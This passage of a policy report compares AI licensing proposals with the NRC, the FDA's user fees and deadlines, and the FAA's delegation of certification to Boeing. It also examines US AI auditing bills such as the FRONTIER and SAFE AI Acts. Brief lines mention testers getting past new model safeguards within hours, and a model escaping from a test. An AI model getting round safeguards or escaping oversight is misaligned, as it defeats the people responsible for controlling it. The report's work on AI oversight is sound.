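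The NRC became faster while it was losing people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. From October 2025 to June 2026 the agency hired 72 people and lost 357. Yet it had made little use of its new hiring and pay powers. By July 2026 it had paid 18 employees a total of $335,000 in bonuses and had not used direct hiring or higher pay. Officials blamed a reorganisation and said their tool for working out which staff they needed was unfinished. Special pay rules would help the EU's AI Office, but only if its managers were ready to use them.

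The NRC's staff are falling behind on routine work. At the end of September 2025, 192 requests to change the licences of operating reactors were awaiting a decision, and nine months later there were 310. The staff finished 79 between April and June 2026, while companies submitted another 113. The shutdown made the backlog worse, but it had ended months before that quarter. The NRC completed 93.5% of these reviews on schedule in the same quarter, so a regulator can meet its deadlines on the cases it finishes while its backlog grows. Even the Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), which proposes abolishing mandatory hearings, recommends having enough staff in the key offices.

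It is too early to tell whether the reforms have made reactors less safe. In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of 27 rule changes, and requested NRC staff's written objections. Whitehouse is worried about political control. He complains that the president dismissed a commissioner without cause, that the White House now reviews the agency's rules before publication, and that commissioners' votes on them are no longer public. Technical staff are a weaker safeguard if officials can overrule them in private, as may have happened with the AI testing centre.

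### How far the comparison goes

Even the new 18-month limit on reviews would be too long for most AI models. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine during an 18-month review. Nuclear companies can tolerate the wait because a plant takes years to build and can run for up to 80 years.

The NRC also has agreed measures, such as fuel temperature and radiation dose, and its calculations are backed by decades of experiments. When a result is too high, engineers know to add water, thicken a wall or run the reactor at lower power. An AI developer can retrain a model or add a filter, but testers may get past the new safeguard within hours, and nobody has agreed how much hacking ability is acceptable in a model.

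The four-month AP1000 renewal is a more promising precedent. The NRC already knew the design, so its staff could concentrate on what had changed. An AI licensing body could similarly take a year to approve a developer's buildings, access controls and testing methods, which change slowly. When a new model arrived, it could then check only the differences. It would still have to test each new model's abilities, because small changes in training can greatly change what a model can do.

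## US drug approval: user fees and review deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Like the nuclear regulator, it gets most of its review funding from the companies it regulates. Since 1992 it has promised those companies a decision by a set date. An AI licensing body would probably want similar fees, and developers would demand deadlines.

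### How the deadlines began

In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug, and if the agency did nothing, the company could start selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days, required evidence that drugs work, and ended approval by default.

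Since then, a shortage of reviewers has kept drugs off the market instead of letting them through. An AI law with a review deadline would also need to settle whether a developer can release a model if the regulator hasn't finished in time.

By 1991 the average drug review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress...*. Companies were losing years of patent protection, and AIDS activists protested that patients were dying while they waited. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to spend the money on faster reviews. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists application fees of $100,000 for 1993, rising to $233,000 for 1996. The fees were meant to pay for about 600 more staff.

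In return, by 1997 the FDA was to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment, the target was six months. Congress shortened the standard target to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine. The FDA can meet a target by rejecting the drug or by telling the company what is wrong with the application. No law forces it to meet the targets, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and a poor record would make renewal harder.

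### What companies pay now

For fiscal 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical trial data, or half that if the application doesn't need such data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each prescription product it has on the market, up to five products per approved application. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application.

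The annual charges are meant to raise 80% of the fee income and the application fees 20%. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* projected total fee income of $1.56 billion for fiscal 2026. At that year's rates, this is about 2,800 annual product charges and the equivalent of 66 full applications, so each full application would supply about 0.3% of the income.

User fees paid for $972 million of the $1,219 million that the FDA spent on drug review staff in fiscal 2025, or about 80%. The programme had the equivalent of 5,151 full-time staff. Recently, the FDA has had more trouble hiring than raising money. It planned to fill 82 new posts in fiscal 2025 but filled 24, while its unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million. The European Commission had similar trouble hiring the staff that its Digital Services Act fees were meant to fund.

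### How much of the speed came from fees

By 2001 the average review took 19 months, down from 33 in 1991. Olson credits the 1992 reform with a 50% increase in review speed. But the timing alone isn't enough to establish that the fees caused the improvement, because the FDA was already adding reviewers.

*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) compared review times for 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 with the FDA's staffing and the applicants' characteristics. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Review staff had been growing quickly for about five years before the user-fee law took effect, because of extra federal money, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The researchers concluded that this long rise in staffing,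 rather than any particular feature of the law, had shortened the reviews.

If every 100 additional staff saved 3.3 months, saving 14 months would take about 420 more people. That is within the range of the hiring the 1992 law was meant to fund, so the result is consistent with fees having helped a great deal. The study shows that taxpayers' money would have worked as well, but it can't establish whether Congress would have supplied it. The time saved per hire must also shrink at some point, since another 600 people could not have cut the remaining 19 months to zero.

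More reviewers would speed up AI licensing only by shortening the wait for review, so they would help less where a test itself takes weeks, as a study with human volunteers does.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. They examined approval dates for new drugs from 1950 to 2004 and found that, after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the two months before a decision was due. They then compared drugs approved in those two months with drugs approved at other times, counting the safety problems that emerged once patients were taking them.

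The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Such withdrawals are rare, so this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The drugs approved just before a deadline also had 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

FDA staff replied in the journal that the data contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant after correction. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn then corrected their own data and reported that the pattern remained. The original odds ratios are therefore unreliable estimates of the size of the effect.

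A 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in 222 mostly newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to the deadline had safety events, such as withdrawals and new warnings, at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews. Fast reviews were evidently not dangerous in themselves, perhaps because reviewers finish the easy cases first.

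The bunching may occur because reviewers rush when time is short, or because the drugs with the most doubtful evidence take the longest to decide. These studies can't fully separate the two explanations, since nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. Either way, a regulator has reason to recheck its last-minute approvals soon after release. An AI licensing body could do this cheaply by rerunning its tests on the model the public is using, with a larger token budget than it had time for before launch.

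It also helps if the regulator can extend its review deadlines. The FDA can add three months when a company submits major new evidence partway through a review. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could change its safeguards two days before the deadline and leave testers to approve a system they had little time to examine.

Comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 law gives weaker evidence about deadlines. *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (Wolfe, 2014) cites a study in which 26.7% of drugs approved after the law received a black-box warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons within 16 years, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Better monitoring of side effects could account for some of the increase.

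### Does industry money buy influence?

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks the fees give drug companies too much say in how the FDA works. The group's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* describes 70 closed meetings from September 2015 to January 2016 in which FDA officials and industry representatives negotiated the goals for the next five years of fees. The current fee law expires in September 2027, and if Congress did not renew it, the FDA would lose most of its money for drug reviewers. Companies can use that deadline to press for quicker reviews without threatening the person reviewing their drug.

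The FDA says it also consulted patient and consumer groups on the current agreement. Carpenter's 2003 study suggests that fees don't speed up reviews more than other funding does. But the study measured how long reviews took, so it isn't evidence about whether industry funding made reviewers more lenient.

Large companies get faster drug approvals. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested whether this was favouritism, using 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. They attributed the advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with companies that had applied many times, and to quicker approval of the first drugs for a disease. These causes are less worrying than corruption, but newcomers still wait longer. An AI regulator would soon know OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing methods well, so a small company's first model could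 take longer to approve even if it were safer.

The fee system has several safeguards:

- The FDA publishes its rates before the financial year begins, and a company can't negotiate its own price.
- The application fee is due on submission, so a company pays the same whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug.
- All fees go into one pool, and a company does not pay the particular people who review its drug.
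- The FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review.

That minimum is what the agency spent in fiscal 1997, about $148 million, adjusted for inflation. It has roughly doubled, to $295 million for fiscal 2026, while fee income has grown more than twelvefold, from $118 million in fiscal 1998 to $1.46 billion in fiscal 2025. The minimum has protected the amount of public money but has not stopped the industry's share from growing. When Congress doesn't cover inflation, the FDA may also have to cut other activities to keep drug review spending above the minimum. An AI law could prevent the industry's share from growing by fixing the public contribution as a share of the budget.

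### Faster routes

The FDA has several ways to let patients have a drug before the usual evidence or review is complete. In a declared emergency, it can authorise a product that may be effective, provided the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation of their covid vaccine on 20 November 2020, after testing it in a trial of about 44,000 people, and received it 21 days later. The FDA had much weaker evidence in March 2020 when it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for covid patients. It revoked that authorisation in June, after trials suggested the drug didn't work.

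Accelerated approval, also introduced in 1992, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit and confirm the benefit later. Removing a drug that fails to show that benefit can take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature births, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because the manufacturer contested the withdrawal.

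A provisional AI licence would need to be much quicker to withdraw. The regulator could grant it for, say, 60 days and make the developer justify any extension, so that the release would end if nobody acted. This would work only if the developer had not published the model's weights.

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aimed to cut review times from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. A company could qualify if its drug met one of five national priorities, which included affordability and manufacturing in the United States. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, companies submitted parts of their applications early and had more contact with reviewers. The review team then presented its recommendation to a panel that included senior officials, but the usual FDA centre was supposed to make the final decision.

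The agency awarded the first vouchers on 16 October 2025 and announced the first approval 54 days later. By November 2026 it had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, some at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026). Another nine were still in the programme.

Reviewers did not always keep to the timetable. In January 2026 Reuters reported that they had delayed two reviews over concerns about safety and effectiveness. One was for Tzield, a diabetes drug, after reports of side effects that included a death. The other was for bitopertin, a treatment for a rare disorder that causes extreme sensitivity to light. Bloomberg's *Rare Malady Drug Goes From FDA Priority to Reject in Four Months* (2026) reported that the FDA rejected bitopertin in February. So a very short target did not force the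 agency to approve a drug, at least when its scientists objected.

But there were signs of pressure on the scientists. RAPS's drug regulation newsletter, *This Week at FDA*, relayed an Associated Press report that reviewers had been free to skip critical steps, and a STAT News report that agency leaders voted on the first voucher drug without the review team. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*.

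The choice of drugs was controversial too. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a voucher was worth over $100 million, more than 20 times the application fee. Yet the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) points out that the priorities were vague and the selection process opaque. In a letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), critics objected that some priorities had nothing to do with the FDA's job. Others suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands for lower prices.

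The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. McGovern writes that Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department says the pilot is continuing. It is too early to know whether the 12 approved drugs will have more safety problems than others. They are also a poor sample for judging whether reviews this short would work in general, because officials chose them, in at least one case because of strong trial results.

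The FDA's final review of a drug is short only because so much of the work comes before it. By the time an application arrives, the company has usually spent years on clinical trials, and the FDA has had a chance to object to their design. A two-month review of an AI model would just about fit between two frontier releases, but the regulator would similarly need to agree the tests before training ended and see results as they came in.

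### Fees from a handful of AI companies

The FDA can afford to lose almost any one of its fee payers, but an AI licensing body with five licensees could not, because each would supply 20% of its fee income if they paid equally. If fees depended on revenue or computing power, which seems fairer to small developers, the largest company might well pay 40% or more.

The law requires the FDA to hold a reserve that covers between 10 and 14 weeks of operations. The table shows how long a reserve of that size would last if an AI regulator funded entirely by fees lost its largest payer.

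| Largest company's share of fees | 10-week reserve lasts | 14-week reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 weeks | 70 weeks |
| 40% | 25 weeks | 35 weeks |
| 60% | 17 weeks | 23 weeks |

A company might stop paying because it had gone bankrupt, merged with a competitor or moved its training abroad, or because the regulator had withdrawn its licence. At a 40% share, officials who withdrew the licence would know they had about six to eight months to find new money or lay off staff. They might still decide correctly, but the licensing body shouldn't have to depend on that.

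Charging each company by the hour, as the nuclear regulator does for reviews, would make this worse, because a company could cut the regulator's income by submitting fewer models. An annual fee is steadier. The law could also make a company keep paying for a year or two after it lost its licence, though that wouldn't help if the company was bankrupt. A firmer safeguard would be to pay the core technical staff from taxes and use fees for work that rises and falls with the number of models, such as outside testing and rented compute. The regulator could then lose its largest licensee and still have enough staff to inspect the others.

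## Boeing, the aviation regulator and the proposal to license private AI auditors

The US drug regulator mostly reviews evidence that companies send it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets an aircraft maker's own employees do much of the reviewing on its behalf. This is a form of delegated verification, in which private parties or a company's own staff do the checking under a regulator's authority. Under several bills in Congress, licensed private auditors would do most of the testing of AI, which is another form of delegated verification. The FAA's experience with Boeing is the best-documented case of how delegation can go wrong, though the FAA had good reasons to delegate.

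### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it can sell a new type of aircraft. The manufacturer divides the design into certification plans, each of which lists the safety rules for one part of the aircraft and how it will show that the part meets them. Someone must then examine the tests and calculations and sign a statement that the part complies.

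American law has long allowed private engineers to sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed them individually and dealt with them directly. Under the system used for the 737 MAX, the FAA authorised Boeing, which chose and managed the employees who signed. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA in this work, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

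About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. That is one official for every 33 employees, and the officials also had their own certification work. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA began by delegating 28 of the project's 87 certification plans and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

### How the flight-control software got through

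The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. The first version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could now trigger it, so a faulty one could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

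The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents explaining this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers told investigators that they did not. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report gives the clearest example of delegation failing to get safety information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test but did not report it to the agency. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

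The FAA had an estimate of the MAX's crash risk in time to act on it, but responded too slowly. A Lion Air MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed 132 days after the Lion Air crash, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had acted.

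In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification. The panel found that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments across several documents, so nobody at the FAA could evaluate it as a whole. It thought the FAA would probably have asked for a special review if its engineers had known the details. The panel did not object to the amount of delegation, provided the regulator stayed involved enough to judge the work for itself.

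AI developers could cause the same problem without hiding anything. A model might pass its hacking tests and later get new software tools, a larger token budget or weaker safeguards. Each change might look minor to the team that made it, and the auditor's report would still describe the earlier system.

### The reform of 2020 and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who sign on its behalf, and to review new safety-critical features itself before delegating work on them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and later changes to them, and managers who interfere with the FAA's representatives can be fined.

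The FAA also took back the final inspection of finished aircraft from Boeing. It stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for individual 787s in 2022.

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a MAX 9 shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and kept no record of the removal. The board blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and found that weak FAA surveillance had contributed.

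This was a fault in the factory, so better design reviews would not have caught it. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off", with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories.

Boeing's representatives also continued to face pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the representatives to approve a MAX that the representative had found did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged pressure came about three years after Congress made such interference punishable.

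Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors did the work in the other weeks. This is a sensible way to hand work back, because officials can compare what Boeing and the FAA find on similar aircraft. An AI regulator could do the same by testing every second model itself and checking whether private auditors found as many faults in the others.

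### Why the FAA delegates at all

In 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the delegated work with government staff would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion, or $180,000 a person. Congress could find the money, but the FAA would have to recruit most of these engineers from the companies it regulates, and their knowledge of new designs would start to go out of date as soon as they left.

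The other argument for delegation is the safety record. Large US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without an accident that killed more than one person on board, and most of their aircraft had been through some form of delegated certification. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. The safety record makes it hard to argue that delegation is inherently reckless, but it also reflects better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance, and nobody can say how much of it is due to delegation.

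The argument is weaker for AI. Boeing's representatives mostly checked designs against detailed rules that engineers had refined over decades, and a crash led to a public investigation that could reveal their mistakes. An AI auditor would often have to invent the test. If the auditor missed a dangerous ability, the mistake might go unnoticed until someone used that ability.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

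Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026)). It would license the auditors and not the developers. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. Under the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years:

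- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain an "independent verification organisation", a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

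The yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's technical qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the organisation departed seriously from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. An auditor would be exempt if it had found the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make.

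The auditor reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the auditor has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If the auditor concludes that new information undermines an earlier report, it must say so within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident with certain causes, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

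The July text's most important gap is that an auditor can only recommend corrections. A developer must reply to the recommendations or face fines of up to $1 million a day, but replying "we disagree" is enough. The government can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but it can't order a better safeguard just because the auditor recommended one, unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order.

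The other difficulty is time. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules through the ordinary American rulemaking procedure, which often takes years. Once the first licensed organisation could take on work, very large developers would have a year to retain an auditor, and the first report might take another six months. Even if officials finished the rules on time and licensed an auditor the same day, that report could arrive two years after the law passed.

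The July bill authorises no money for any of this. It lets the under secretary charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, also included auditors, but it would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's testing centre in addition to the fees from licensing them, according to Roll Call. The Cato Institute points out that it would also have paid for government experts to check the auditors' results.

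### The November revision and its rivals

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision covers evaluators' access to models and would have the government assign auditors to developers. It also provides for a new office in the Commerce Department and for corrective orders, which would close the largest gap in the July text. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

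Two rival bills go further. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes it a true licensing bill, though it also relies on private verification organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would use government testers instead. The sponsors' outline promised safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency powers (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026)). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft text of 2 December would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block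 a release. The testing centre could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities.

This resembles the nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, except that the evaluators would run tests as well as watch. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long wait in this field, but it might still be too short for a testing centre of at most 80 people to recruit evaluators for every developer.

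Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress, would require much less of the government. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found a listed type of imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the danger was imminent.

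Registration would be quick and cheap to run, but would give the department little control over the evaluators' quality. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies it had been promoting publicly since June.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on large AI developers. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers this way, so it has experience running such a system. The new office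 will collect developers' disclosures and reports of serious incidents, which are due within 72 hours, but it will not approve models.

| Proposal or law | Who tests the models | Main work of the public body | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private organisations | License auditors, review reports, issue emergency orders | Licensing rules due in 180 days |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators | Set standards, test models, block releases | Most measures start after 18 months |
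| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Register evaluators and act on warnings | Warnings due in 72 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the developers | Collect and review reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas New York regulates. Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in place.

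Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, the White House's group on advanced AI, has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Congress has not passed any of these bills, so developers will be choosing auditors before there is a system for licensing them.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The July FRONTIER Act would make auditors more independent than Boeing's representatives were. The auditors would work for a separate organisation, and the government would receive their findings at the same time as the developer. Boeing's representatives could know about the 10-second simulator test for years without the FAA learning of it.

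But the developer would still choose its auditor and, unless the department's rules said otherwise, pay it. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result of a yearly compliance audit, but it leaves the licensed organisations' conflicts of interest to the under secretary's regulations. Even with such payments banned, an auditor is under pressure to be lenient because it wants next year's contract. If only six developers were large enough to need a licensed auditor, losing one as a client could cost an auditor much of its income. Nothing in the July text stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

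An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 473 factories and published the results in 2013. Factories had been choosing and paying their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. The true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

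Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Smoke is also far easier to measure than an AI model's abilities. Still, this is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, and it supports Trahan's plan to have the government assign them. Assigning auditors would work best alongside a central fund to pay them and repeated tests.

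A central fund would need a levy, and the July bill's registration fee is too narrow to serve as one. The government would also have to know which auditors were competent to test each model and had staff free before its launch. Using government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, avoids the payment problem, but only if the government can hire them.

### The case for private governance, and the objections

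Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the approval of models without known criteria, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise private bodies to write standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that private bodies can hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a public agency, and that the government could withdraw authorisation from a body that did poor work.

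Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. It likes that the bill lets competing organisations improve their own testing methods instead of writing one method into law. Private auditors could also ease the hiring problem that slowed every public body in the earlier cases, because they can pay market salaries without waiting for civil service reform. But they would recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the AI companies and the British institute.

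Supporters and critics agree that the tests are immature but draw different conclusions from this. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, argues for private verifiers "because the tests don’t exist yet", and predicts that competition will produce them quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected in its comments on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI that third-party audits and other central requirements depend on methods that nobody has developed. It said the framework therefore lists as duties steps that have to happen in sequence.

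Competition would produce better tests only if auditors gained business by finding faults. When developers choose their auditors, one with a demanding new test may lose clients to one without it. The government could change that by assigning more work to auditors whose findings others can reproduce, but it would then need its own technical staff who can recognise a good test.

The July bill would also have auditors make a partly political judgement. It defines protections as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Engineers can estimate how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how many lives a better programming assistant is worth. Elected officials or a public regulator should set that balance, and auditors should measure whether a model meets it. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans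 for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), campaign groups asked for this division of labour, with the government setting binding standards and independent bodies carrying out mandatory audits.

The July bill makes licensed auditors immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad would leave auditors with little reason to be careful except the threat of losing their licence.

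Some in the industry already think the proposals are too burdensome. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. Auditors with access to unreleased models would indeed give thieves another target. The public body should therefore inspect the auditors' security too, which would add to its workload.

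### The work that stays with the government

Officials licensing AI auditors would have to decide whether an applicant's tests could detect a dangerous ability, and later whether its methods had become obsolete. Both decisions would require technical staff. Revoking a licence would be even harder if there were only two or three auditors. After the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of the energy company Enron, large American companies had only four big firms to choose from. An AI regulator might hesitate to remove one of three auditors if that left several developers with nobody to test their next models.

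The July bill lets the under secretary demand an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, but a licensed auditor would carry it out. The government would need its own testers and compute for a fully independent check. If 10% of an auditor's results were wrong, repeating 10 randomly chosen tests would have a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and repeating 30 would have a 96% chance. Officials would also need to run each test several times before they could call a difference from the auditor's result an error.

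After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect financial auditors. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined. That figure overstates the average because the board picks many of the riskier audits. But these auditors were established firms in a profession with detailed standards, whereas AI auditors would be new and would lack such standards.

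The records must be good enough for officials to repeat the work. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The July bill requires auditors and very large developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. For an AI test, useful records would include the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the token budget and every failed attempt. If a developer kept only a summary, officials could be left, like the FAA, with fragmented information that nobody could piece together.

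An auditor that approved a model shouldn't investigate why the model escaped from a test or helped with an attack, because the auditor might have to criticise its own work. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from Boeing and the FAA, so it could criticise both over the door plug blowout. The July bill gives the under secretary incident reports within 72 hours but sets up no comparable investigator.

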